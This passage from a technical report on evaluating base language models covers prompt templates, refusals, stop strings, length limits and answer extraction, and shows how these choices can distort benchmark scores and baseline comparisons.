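Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how often base models try to answer a question. They gave 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH training set to DeepSeek-V3-Base, DeepSeek-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each model received the problems with no template, with the R1 template and with Qwen's mathematics template. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was an attempt to answer the question, regardless of its quality.

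The Qwen2.5 models did best with the bare question, which they answered 100% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B and the two DeepSeek models answered more often in the R1 template. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate on bare questions, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it is a nearly pure base model. With a suitable template, however, it and all the other models could find correct solutions within eight attempts, so it did not lack mathematical ability. Comparing DeepSeek-V3-Base with Qwen2.5-7B on bare questions would therefore partly measure how readily each model responds to a question with an answer.

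Liu and colleagues then scored the two Qwen2.5-Math models on five mathematics benchmarks. They always took the most probable token and stopped after 3,000 tokens. The figures are percentages correct:

| Base model and benchmark | Four solved examples | R1 template | Qwen template | No template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| AMC | 20.0 | 9.6 | 32.5 | 43.4 |
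| MATH500 | 50.4 | 21.2 | 33.0 | 61.8 |
| Minerva | 12.1 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.9 | 2.2 | 22.8 | 28.4 |
| Average | 19.7 | 7.9 | 24.2 | 33.1 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 (printed as 0.2) |
| AMC | 22.5 | 0.0 | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| MATH500 | 61.6 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 69.0 |
| Minerva | 10.7 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 20.9 | 0.1 | 16.6 | 34.7 |
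| Average | 23.8 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 38.2 |

The printed 0.2 must be an error. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a single run can score 0%, 3.3%, 6.7% and so on, but not 0.2%. The model's average of 38.2 requires a score of about 20, which is 6 problems out of 30, and 0.2 is that result as a fraction. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) independently reports 20.7% for the same base model, with a margin of 3.8 points. It also reports 64.3% on MATH500, nearly 5 points below the best score here.

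With the no-template score as the reference, the 7B model's elicitation bias on MATH500 is −69.0 points with the R1 template, −18.4 with the Qwen template and −7.4 with four examples. A score from 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so the first two gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The Qwen template scored higher on average than four examples but 11 points lower on MATH500, so which of the two works better depends on the benchmark. The AIME scores are too noisy to add much. For example, the 1.5B model's higher score with the Qwen template comes from one extra problem. Liu and colleagues tried only four framings, so a wider search might have raised the reference score.

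A score of exactly zero on 500 problems may partly reflect a scoring error. The R1 template includes an instruction to put the answer inside tags, and a scorer that looked for it elsewhere could reject correct answers. Liu and colleagues don't separate wrong answers from correct ones the scorer missed. The 1.5B model scored 21.2% with the same template, so the scorer could recognize some correct answers, but it could still have missed more of the larger model's.

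Liu and colleagues' training runs are another reason not to attribute the low scores to missing ability. They trained the 1.5B model with reinforcement learning under each framing, and all three reached an average of about 40% when the training questions were suitable. With the Qwen template, the best result came from training on GSM8K, whose grade-school problems are much easier than the test problems and are unlikely to have taught the model competition mathematics. Liu and colleagues argue that the templates had suppressed an ability that training then restored.

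### Why Qwen2.5 might not need a template

Liu and colleagues, who had no access to the training data, hypothesize that Qwen's developers pretrained on questions and answers joined into continuous text. Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included question-answer pairs from chat models. If these appeared without a template, a bare question would be the most natural prompt for an answer, and adding any text around it would make the prompt less like the training data.

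The researchers came close to testing whether pretraining on joined questions and answers makes a model score badly with a chat template. They continued the pretraining of a Llama-3.2-3B model, first on mathematical web text and then on joined questions and answers. It scored 18.4% on MATH500 after the web text and 0.6% after the joined pairs. Reinforcement learning with the R1 template then raised the score to 50.0%. If the two earlier scores also came from the R1 template, which seems likely, then training on joined pairs produced the same collapse as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The published results don't include a score without a template, which would have made the case much stronger.

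Memorised test questions could also favour the bare format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 with a chat template. The model got 40.0% of the problems right when given the full text and 6.8% when given only the first 40% of each problem. Some of the answers to the shortened problems may be guessable, but others are hard to explain unless the model had seen the problem before. If it had, a bare question would match the memorised text more closely than one wrapped in a template. Part of the 69.0% would then be recall, and the reference score would overstate how well the model solves new problems.

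### Other tests of templates

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, support the no-template result with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B base, which did clearly better without a template than with the alternatives they tried. They sampled at temperature 1 and allowed up to 32,768 tokens, so the result doesn't depend on the earlier experiment's short token limit or decoding rule.

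In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding a chat template lowered accuracy for all six models tested, usually by a substantial amount. The prompts with and without the template had the same content, including one solved example. The sample was small, at 200 mathematics questions per model. The models included Qwen3-8B, which is Qwen's name for a post-trained model, so the result doesn't concern base weights alone.

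The reports about Qwen3-1.7B-Base are harder to reconcile. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) write that chat-formatted prompts made the model produce "token-level gibberish", and conclude that the base checkpoint cannot parse the special tokens. They switched to raw prompts that began "Answer the following question." They give no count of the failures and did not test their explanation.

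*DUET* (2026) used the template that ships with the same weights for every training and evaluation prompt. It trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and Liu and colleagues point out that a model that never produces a correct answer gets no reward to learn from. *DUET*'s template-wrapped prompts therefore seem unlikely to have led only to gibberish. The difference in results might come from the tasks, since *DUET* set mathematics and coding problems while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked open-ended questions such as what fascinates the model. One of the setups may also have had a formatting fault. Printing the tokens and applying the closing-marker check to these weights would be an easy way to narrow down the cause.

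The label "Qwen" or "base" is too broad for an evaluator to choose a prompt format from. It is safer to test each checkpoint on a separate set of items with a bare question, a few-shot prompt and any plausible template, then use the format that scores best for that checkpoint in the final test.

### Refusals from base models

An assistant frame can lower a base model's score even when the model processes the format correctly. In many documents where an assistant receives a dangerous request, the assistant refuses, so a base model may predict a refusal.

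In a 2024 experiment, interpretability researchers gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They always took the most probable token and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat models built on them. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

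All three base models worked inside an assistant frame, each with a different one. Qwen worked with its own chat template. Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense with its template, so the researchers changed the role word "model" to "assistant" and added colons after the role names to make the frame look more like ordinary dialogue. They used only the labels "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:" for LLaMA. They didn't run the models without a frame, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the refusals the frame caused. The researchers also warned against relying on the exact rates, because small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a base model's output.

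One reader replied that these might not be base models in the traditional sense, since Qwen2's pretraining included instruction data, and suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. Gemma 2's developers had also filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data. Neither point explains LLaMA 1's refusals. Its web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet it refused about half of the requests, usually in short, blunt statements unlike an assistant's long explanations. The reader therefore accepted that the reply was not a full explanation, but still thought it plausible that newer training data makes refusals more fluent. Qi and colleagues (2024) had separately found refusals in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 1 7B. No later experiment appears to have tested base models on the same harmful requests with and without an assistant frame, which is the comparison evaluators most need.

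Refusals could greatly lower scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. Suppose a base model can answer 60% of the questions but refuses 48% of them, regardless of whether it knows the answer. Its score would be $0.52 \times 0.60 = 0.31$, a bias of −29 points. The real loss might be much smaller, since an exam question about virology looks less like a harmful request than the instructions in JailbreakBench do.

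An evaluator can count refusals separately from wrong answers, then ask the refused questions again in a few-shot prompt formatted as an exam page, where the model is unlikely to continue with a refusal. For multiple-choice questions, likelihood scoring avoids written refusals because it compares only the supplied answers.

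## Ending the answer: end-of-document tokens, stop strings and length limits

A base model can write the correct answer and still lose credit because it kept writing. The evaluation software can also cut a model off just before it gives the answer. Which of these happens depends largely on how generation ends.

A model's answer can end in three ways. The model may produce an end token, which for a base model is normally the end-of-document token. The software may find a stop string, which is text chosen by the evaluator, in the output. If neither happens, the software stops the model when the output reaches a length limit.

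Each of these can go wrong. Suppose a few-shot prompt ends by asking what 12 pens cost at 3 for £2, so the correct answer is 8. These invented outputs would all lose the point:

In a run-on, the model answers the question, then writes a new question and answers that too:

```
12 pens make 4 groups of 3, and 4 x 2 = 8. The answer is 8.
Question: A bus leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 10:35. How many
minutes does the journey take?
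The answer is 55.
```

Stop string fires too early (the stop string is a line break)
  [empty, because the model began with a line break]

Length limit too low
  12 pens make 4 groups of 3, and 4 x
```

An extractor that takes the last number would return 55 for the first output, nothing for the second and 4 for the third.

The end-of-document token rarely stops a base model after its answer in a few-shot prompt, because the solved examples lead the model to write another question. The evaluator needs a stop string for this format, such as "Question:".

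The software also has to stop at the end-of-document token. If it waits for a chat template's closing marker instead, a base model can finish one document and carry on into an unrelated one. The software can miss a stop string if it compares token IDs instead of text. Many tokenizers join a full stop and a line break into one token, so the token for a line break alone may never appear.

### The masked end-of-document token

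The best-documented case of run-on comes from Baidu, where Li and colleagues investigated the halved BBH score described earlier. They had trained an existing checkpoint on another 200 billion tokens, of which half were general text, 30% mathematics and 20% code. Scores improved on 15 of their 16 benchmarks, with GSM8K rising from 53.60 to 68.54, but BBH fell from 47.27 to 25.14. The gains in mathematics made it doubtful that the model had lost its capacity for multi-step reasoning.

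They grouped the 6,511 BBH questions by answer format. Scores fell in every group, including multiple choice, where the score dropped from 47.48 to 21.18. They then read the outputs for the 5,545 questions that allow only a fixed set of answers. For these questions, a filter reduces each response to a short answer, which the scorer compares with the answer key.

The filtered answers had a median length of 3 characters before the extra training and 96 after. One in ten was longer than 1,900 characters. One response contained "So the answer is Yes" followed immediately by a web address and the start of a forum page about calculating expected returns. In about 60% of the responses with extra text, that text began with the marker that opens a web document in Baidu's training data.

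The cause was in the training code, which left the end-of-document token out of the loss. The token made up 0.1% of the training data and was in the right places, but the model only learned to process it as input and got no training in predicting it.

Li and colleagues describe this as missing supervision, but the effect is probably stronger. The mask removed the only positions where the end-of-document token was the correct prediction. As with unused chat markers, training on the remaining positions could only lower the token's score, which would explain why a checkpoint that used to stop no longer did. The frequent web-document markers suggest that the model still detected where a document should end and went straight to the next one.

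Li and colleagues then repeated the training with the token restored to the loss and everything else unchanged, including the data. The new checkpoint scored 66.44 on BBH.

The identity for measured accuracy shows where the points went. An exact-match scorer can't credit a filtered answer that begins with anything but the correct answer, so the term for accidental credit is zero. Measured accuracy is then the share of filtered answers that begin correctly, times the share of those that the scorer credits. For the checkpoint with the masked token, this gives $0.6925 \times 0.3734 = 0.2586$. The products for all three checkpoints match the reported scores on these 5,545 questions to within rounding:

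| Checkpoint | Begins with the correct answer | Credited, out of those | Product | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 50.39% | 99.82% | 50.30% | 50.30% |
| After it, token masked | 69.25% | 37.34% | 25.86% | 25.86% |
| After it, token restored | 69.31% | 99.69% | 69.10% | 69.09% |

After the extra training, the model reached the correct answer 19 percentage points more often, but its measured score fell by 24 points. Run-on lowered the masked checkpoint's score by about 43 points. The masked and restored checkpoints reached the correct answer almost equally often, so the repair seems to have changed little on these questions except how the model ended its answers.

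Counting every answer that begins with the key as correct is slightly generous. In one published example, the key is (A) and the model answered "(A) and (B)", which is wrong but would be counted as correct. Such cases are probably rare, since the restored checkpoint matched the key exactly on 69.09% of the questions.

Run-on may also have lowered scores that looked normal. On HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, the score rose from 28.05 to 32.32 with the token masked, which looks like ordinary progress. With the token restored, it reached 42.07, or 69 of the 164 problems instead of 53. Some of this gap could be chance, since it comes from a single pair of training runs. Restoring the token changed scores by less than 0.2 points on PIQA and HellaSwag, which evaluators usually score by likelihood, a method that doesn't require the model to stop.

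All of this evidence comes from one unnamed model in a preprint, so it doesn't show how common the error is. The size of the effect also depends on the scorer, which used exact matching for about 94% of the BBH questions. The error could plausibly occur elsewhere, though. The Beam developers deliberately leave the first token of each new document out of the loss, and a mask placed one position too early would remove the end-of-document token instead.

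An evaluator who has only the weights can't inspect the training code, but can give the model several complete short documents and measure the probability of the end-of-document token after the last word of each. If that probability is close to zero every time, the model is unlikely to stop on its own under any prompt.

### Stop strings that fire too early

A stop string protects against run-on output but can cut off the answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, the audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found an extreme case in RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions. The benchmark's official software ends generation at the first line break, which works for a model that replies with a single letter. Qwen3.6, a post-trained model, writes out its reasoning first and produced a line break before any answer. Every output was empty, and the model scored 0.0% on all five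 parts of the benchmark. Without the stop string, it scored between 81.4% and 90.1%, with a mean of 85.9%.

According to the audit's main text, the comparison involved two changes besides the stop string: a token limit high enough for the reasoning to finish, and the removal of the reasoning before answer extraction. According to a worked example in the appendix, only the stop string differed. In either case, the stop string explains the score of zero, because it left nothing to extract. If the other settings changed too, the full recovery to 85.9% may have depended on them.

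A line-break stop string sharply lowers Qwen3.6's score, but removing it can make another model's score depend on the extractor. Primus-Merged, a tuned cybersecurity model with 8 billion parameters, often gave the correct letter and then continued in prose. Without the stop string, it scored 0.3% when the whole output had to match the answer key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

The 85.9-point gap is not an estimate for base models, which have had no post-training to make them reason at length before every answer. But software still stops a base model's output at the first match for a stop string, wherever the answer is. If the solved examples in a few-shot prompt put each answer on the line below "Answer:", a base model will probably begin with a line break, and a line-break stop string will return nothing. If the examples contain solutions several lines long, the same stop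 string will keep only the first line. Coding tests often stop at the next function definition, which cuts off any helper function that the solution defines further down.

A suitable stop string appears between the solved examples but never inside one. The two line breaks that OLMES puts between examples work when answers are one line long, but not when solutions have several paragraphs. An evaluator can check by searching the example answers for the stop string before running the model. This check won't catch every problem, since the model may format its answers differently from the examples.

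Extra text is also easier to fix than missing text, because an evaluator can cut a saved output at any time but has to run the model again to recover text that was never generated. It is safer to generate past the likely end of the answer, save the full output and apply the stop string afterwards. The audit also recommends saving raw outputs, so that evaluators can rescore them under different rules. Generating the extra text takes more computation, which can be considerable if most outputs run to the length limit.

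### Length limits and unfinished answers

The audit also describes a length limit too low for the model to run at all. SecEval, another cybersecurity benchmark, allows five tokens of output, enough for a few letters. The service through which the researchers used GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The software saved the error messages as answers, and the extractor matched enough stray letters in them to produce a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. A base model run on an evaluator's own machine won't face this minimum, but software that saves errors as answers can give any model a falsely low score.

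More often, the limit is long enough for a short answer but too short for the reasoning that leads to it. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separates the effect of the limit from accuracy:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{finished}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{finished}).$$

A response counts as finished if it stops within the length limit, and an unfinished response scores zero. Yang separated finished from unfinished responses to compare 20 reasoning models with the models they came from before reinforcement learning. Yang calls the earlier models "bases", but they had already learned to write long reasoning, so they are not base models in this report's sense.

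These models finished many more of their solutions when the token limit was higher. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, five of the starting models finished between 12% and 65% of their physics solutions. At 16,000 tokens, they finished between 82% and 93%. On MATH500, they finished between 56% and 90% at the two lower limits and between 92% and 97% at 16,000 tokens.

An unfinished solution could still mean that the model doesn't know how to solve the problem. To test this, Yang picked problems on which reinforcement learning had raised both the finishing rate and the score at a tight token limit, using half of the responses to pick the problems and the other half to score them. Most of the starting models' apparent lack of ability on these problems came from the limit. On the problems picked at 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% at that limit and 80% at 64,000 tokens, while the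 versions trained with reinforcement learning scored 68% at 4,000. On the problems picked at 8,000 tokens, the starting models rose from 38% to 59%, compared with 65% for the trained versions.

Yang also tested one pretrained base model, Qwen2.5-7B. It finished 98% of its responses within 2,000 tokens, while Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, finished 65%. A limit that is long enough for a base model can therefore cut off over a third of a tuned version's responses. If the tuned version's score is the reference, this truncation lowers it and makes the base model's elicitation bias look smaller than it is.

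The 98% figure may not apply to other base models, because Qwen2.5 is unusually likely to answer a bare question. A response can also be finished in Yang's sense without containing an answer, for example when a base model replies with another question and then stops.

Cheng and colleagues compared output lengths more broadly, giving three base models and their tuned versions 100 prompts for each of four kinds of task. They drew 100 outputs per prompt with a limit of 4,000 tokens, which few outputs reached. They conclude from plots of the length distributions that the tuned models generally wrote more, and that the base models often treated a story prompt as a short text to continue.

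Their other results give a more mixed picture of average length. They report the total entropy of a model's outputs, $H$, which measures how unpredictable a whole output is, and a per-token version that they define as $\exp(H / \mathbb{E}[N])$, where $N$ is the output length. Dividing $H$ by the logarithm of the per-token figure therefore gives the mean length. The table shows the results in tokens, rounded to the nearest ten, with the base model before each arrow and the tuned version after it:

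| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 270 → 260 | 360 → 190 | 320 → 380 |
| Coding | 400 → 390 | 280 → 530 | 510 → 410 |
| Sentence completion | 530 → 220 | 510 → 220 | 500 → 890 |
| Story writing | 350 → 550 | 660 → 440 | 330 → 1,120 |

The base model wrote more on average in seven of the 12 comparisons, although the gap is tiny in two of them. This could be consistent with the plots if most base outputs are short but a minority are long enough to raise the mean well above the typical length. An evaluator can't assume that a base model will write less or more than its tuned version, and needs to measure output lengths for each checkpoint and prompt.

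Raising the limit doesn't help a model that is stuck in a loop. In one Baidu example, the model had to work out the date a week before 5 March 1973. It wrote "that is March 5, 1973 minus 7 days" over and over and never chose an option. Reading a few outputs that reach the limit is enough to tell loops from unfinished reasoning.

An evaluator can also put bounds on how much the limit matters. Let $s$ be the measured score and $u$ the share of outputs that reached the limit before giving an answer. If those outputs earned nothing, the score without a limit, $s_\infty$, satisfies

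$$s \le s_\infty \le s + u.$$

Suppose a test has 200 questions, the scorer credits 90 answers, and 30 other outputs are cut off by the length limit. The score is 45%, and without the limit it would be between 45% and 60%. This range assumes that the model always takes the most probable token, so that a higher limit extends the unfinished outputs without changing the others. It also assumes that the 90 credited answers would still be credited, which may not hold if outputs run on. The evaluator can narrow the range by continuing only the 30 unfinished outputs.

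Dropping the 30 unfinished questions would give 90 out of 170, or 53%, but this is probably too high because unfinished questions tend to be harder. Yang found that a model finished more problems after reinforcement learning, and that its accuracy among finished responses fell because the extra problems were harder.

### What to log in every run

Evaluators would catch most of these failures by logging why each output stopped, how many tokens the model wrote, and whether text continued after the answer. The summary for each run then needs the share of outputs with each stop reason, the median and 90th-percentile length, and the share of outputs that continued past the answer.

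| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Many outputs reach the limit after giving an answer | Run-on | Cut the saved text after the answer |
| Many outputs reach the limit without an answer | Unfinished reasoning or a loop | Read some of them, then raise the limit if they are still making progress |
| A stop string fires after very few tokens | The stop string appears before the answer | Remove it and run the model again |
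| The model produces an end token without answering | It continued the prompt as some other kind of document | Change the prompt |
| No stop reason, or an error | The model never ran | Fix the request and discard the score |

To count run-ons, the evaluator can search each output for the phrase that introduces the answer in the solved examples, such as "The answer is", and flag any output with more text after the answer. The count should include outputs with wrong answers, because the extra text can also cause a wrong answer to be scored as correct. Outputs without the phrase need a separate count. The evaluator can check whether the search works by reading a few dozen outputs.

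The three measurements are more useful together, because a run-on can end with a normal stop reason if the model eventually produces a stop string, and a long output may be careful reasoning rather than a run-on. In the Baidu case, the share of correct answers with extra text after them rose from 0.18% to 62.66% between two checkpoints. A jump like that is a reason to read the outputs before concluding that a lower score means a weaker model.

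## Finding and scoring the answer

The evaluator has to score the model's output. Multiple-choice tests allow several scoring methods, and the choice of method can change whether the same model passes a question.

### One question scored four ways

Suppose an early checkpoint gets this question:

```
Question: Why can we see the Moon at night?
 A. It is hot
 B. It reflects light from the Sun
 C. It burns gas
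 D. It glows in the dark
Answer:
```

The evaluator can compare the letters after this prompt, or remove the options and compare the full answer texts after "Answer:". These are invented results, with log-probabilities closer to zero meaning more likely text:

| Option | Probability of the letter | Tokens in the text | Log-probability of the text | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
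| A | 0.11 | 3 | −6.0 | −2.0 |
| B (correct) | 0.08 | 6 | −7.8 | −1.3 |
| C | 0.06 | 3 | −8.4 | −2.8 |
| D | 0.05 | 5 | −9.5 | −1.9 |

Scoring the letters and scoring the answer text by total log-probability both give A, which is wrong. Dividing the text's total by its number of tokens gives B, which is right. If the model instead writes "It reflects light from the Sun" without a letter, an extractor that requires a letter marks it wrong, while one that matches the text marks it right.

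Letter scoring requires the model to connect each letter with the text beside it. Early checkpoints often can't do this, as with the OLMo checkpoints that Gu and colleagues tracked. A checkpoint may favor A regardless of the text beside it. The evaluator can test for this by rotating the options and checking whether the model's choice follows the text or stays with the letter.

Scoring the full text of each answer avoids relying on the letters, but it makes the score depend on the answer's length. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so long answers tend to lose. Length normalisation replaces the total $\ell_i$ with $\ell_i / |a_i|$, where $|a_i|$ is the number of tokens or characters in the answer. This can overcorrect and favour a long answer with a predictable ending. In "the United States of America", the last two words barely lower $\ell_i$ but still increase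 $|a_i|$.

Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the answer has without the question:

$$\ell_i - \log P(a_i \mid \text{“Answer:”}).$$

This removes the advantage of common phrases. If "It is hot" has a log-probability of −5.5 without the question and the correct answer has −13.0, their corrected scores are −0.5 and +5.2, so the correct answer scores higher. No correction helps with an option such as "none of the above", because the model can't evaluate it unless the prompt includes the other options.

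### A likelihood method for early checkpoints

Luan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *BOSE*, developed a scoring method for each of two kinds of test: one for multiple-choice questions and one for open-ended questions. For multiple choice, they turn the question into a statement and fill in each answer. Instead of comparing "Answer: A" with "Answer: B", the evaluator compares "The capital of China is Beijing" with "The capital of China is Shanghai". The text with the lowest perplexity wins. For a text of $N$ tokens, perplexity is

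$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right),$$

so the method normalises for length automatically.

They tested the new method on checkpoints of their own models with 1 and 2 billion parameters. They measured stability with Kendall's $\tau$ between the score and the amount of training. $\tau$ is 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than all earlier ones. The average $\tau$ across MMLU, its Chinese counterpart CMMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro rose from 0.59 with letter scoring to 0.84 with the new method for the smaller model, and from 0.78 to 0.87 for the larger one.

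A score that rises steadily during training is easier to use than one that fluctuates around chance, but it isn't necessarily accurate, since a measure of fluency would also rise steadily. A method that suits early checkpoints may also underestimate later ones, because letter scoring can overtake text scoring as training continues.

### A prompt for open-ended questions

For open-ended questions, Luan and colleagues prompt the model with solved examples labelled "Problem:" and "Solution:". Each solution starts with "Let's think step by step" and puts the final answer in `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around text. Generation stops when the model writes "Problem:". They compare this prompt with the bare instruction that evaluators usually give to tuned models.

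Llama-3.1-8B base averaged 4.5% with the bare instruction and 36.9% with the new prompt across five mathematics benchmarks and one logic benchmark. Adding solved examples to the instruction, without the labels, raised its average to only 12.1%. Qwen2.5-7B base gained less from the new prompt, rising from 44.3% to 55.4%.

A second scoring run suggests that most of the improvement came from better answers, not from answers that were easier to extract. Luan and colleagues had a language model rescore the outputs of one tested model, which they don't name but whose scores match those of Llama-3.1-8B. On Gaokao2023EN, a set of mathematics questions from Chinese university entrance exams, the tested model scored 1.0% with the bare instruction when graded by the original extractor and 4.9% when graded by the judge. With the new prompt, it scored 23.4% and 24.4%. Using the judge on the old outputs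 therefore recovered about 4 points, and the new prompt added nearly 20 more.

The new prompt also made base models' rankings more similar to those of their tuned versions. Across six Llama models, the average $\tau$ between the two rankings rose from 0.41 to 0.78. On three of the six benchmarks, 14 of the 15 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings, up from 11. These models range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, so they should be fairly easy to rank. For 16 of the researchers' own checkpoints, $\tau$ rose only from 0.07 to 0.26, so the base models' ranking would be little help to a developer choosing among similar checkpoints.

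Stability improved less for open-ended questions than for multiple choice. The average $\tau$ on the six open-ended benchmarks rose from 0.34 to 0.41 for the smaller model and from 0.46 to 0.54 for the larger one. The average gains of 0.129 and 0.082 that the paper attributes to open-ended tasks cover all nine benchmarks.

### Two readings of the same outputs

Developers often train base models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then report that scores rose in other subjects too. The extractor can produce part of that rise. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from a question about a runner's speed. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The version trained with reinforcement learning put the letter B in a box. Both answers were correct, but an extractor that reads only boxes marked only the trained model's answer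 as correct.

To measure the effect, Lyu scored the same saved outputs twice. One reading used an extractor $h$ copied from public evaluation or training code. The other used a fixed extractor $\omega$, written for the study, which accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in the text. If $A_x(m)$ is the accuracy of model $m$ as read by extractor $x$, the trained model's gain over its base model under that extractor is

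$$\Delta_x = A_x(\text{trained}) - A_x(\text{base}).$$

Lyu calls $\Delta_h$ the reported gain. The format gain, $D = \Delta_h - \Delta_\omega$, is the part of the reported gain that disappears under the fixed extractor. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points under the box-only extractor and 9.8 under the fixed extractor. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

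The main result covers four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (twice), Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Lyu combined 46 comparisons on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge in which the public extractor showed a clear gain and the fixed extractor could read both models' answers. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractor but only 4.0 with the fixed one. Format accounted for 82% of the public extractor's gain, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%. When language models read a sample of the responses in place of the fixed extractor, format accounted for 77%.

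The share of the gain due to format depends on the extractor and the prompt. It was 83% to 85% with the two extractors that read only boxed answers, but 56% with Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which also reads letters in the text. In a pilot with a different prompt, it was 31% for one pair of models on MMLU. The base model in that pilot gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, so much of the trained model's advantage came from giving an answer at all.

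For Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with the DAPO recipe, format accounted for only 2% of the gain, with an interval from −19% to 20%. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the base model gave one 99% of the time. This pair differs from the others in size, training recipe and developer, so we can't tell which of these mattered.

This is a single-author preprint, and Lyu didn't reproduce the developers' evaluations. The 82% applies to new outputs and particular combinations of extractor and benchmark, so it isn't an estimate of how much of any published gain comes from format.

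### The base model's own score

Rearranging the formula for the format gain shows its connection to elicitation bias:

$$D = [A_\omega(\text{base}) - A_h(\text{base})] - [A_\omega(\text{trained}) - A_h(\text{trained})].$$

The first bracket is what the public extractor takes from the base model's score, and the second is what it takes from the trained model's. A large format gain usually means that the base score is much too low. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a prompt asking for a box, the MMLU scores were:

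| Model | Box-only extractor | Fixed extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 24.0% | 53.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 57.4% |

The box-only extractor lowered the base model's score by 29.6 points and the trained model's by only 1.6. Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so an evaluator who saw only the base model's lowered score might conclude that the model had no general knowledge.

A small format gain doesn't mean that the base score is right, because an extractor can misread the outputs of both models. When the prompt didn't ask for a box, a box-only extractor found an answer in at most 3% of the outputs of Qwen2.5-32B base, so it can't have scored the model above 3%. Yet the measured gain from reinforcement learning happened to be about the same as with the fixed extractor.

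The share of outputs in which an extractor finds an answer is its extraction rate. Lyu measured it on 3,000 multiple-choice outputs from each of five base models:

| Base model | Box only | "Answer: X" line | Box or letter in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.5% | 26.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.0% | 5.7% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0% | 1.6% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.5% | 4.6% | 67.2% |
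| Mistral-7B | 3.6% | 33.8% | 76.2% |

A score can't exceed the extraction rate, so a low rate is an early sign that the score may be falsely low. The rate is also easy to measure before anyone trains the model further.

Even the fixed extractor missed some answers. In the sample that language models also graded, the extractor scored the base models at 53.7%, while the language models scored them at 60.0%. The prompt may have lowered the base models' scores further, since Lyu used a chat template wherever the checkpoint came with one.

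### The dispute over low starting scores

In the 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting models' scores in seven reinforcement learning papers with the developers' own figures or with standardised results such as those in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores than these sources did. In several cases, the model scored worse after training than the starting model did in the better evaluation. Chandak and colleagues argue that better prompts, answer parsing and sampling settings could have produced the same improvement without training.

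One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, some of which were useless as a guide to the right answer. The model started at 49.4% on MATH500. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, rewarding at random added 21.4, and rewarding any response that contained a boxed expression added 13.8.

If the starting score were the 64.3% from *A Sober Look*, those gains would shrink to 14.2, 6.5 and −1.1 points. This comparison may understate the gains, because a better protocol could also raise the trained models' scores. Chandak and colleagues accept that it is not fully fair to give solved examples to the base model but not the trained one, but they argue that training should at least raise scores more than a few solved examples do. A better test is to score both models with the same protocol, or at least the same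 extractor, as Lyu did.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the Spurious Rewards team, acknowledges that different prompts give different starting scores but reports that the team's findings hold across several prompts. It also reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the starting model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. That is nearly as much as random rewards had added, which supports the essay's claim that the original starting score was too low.

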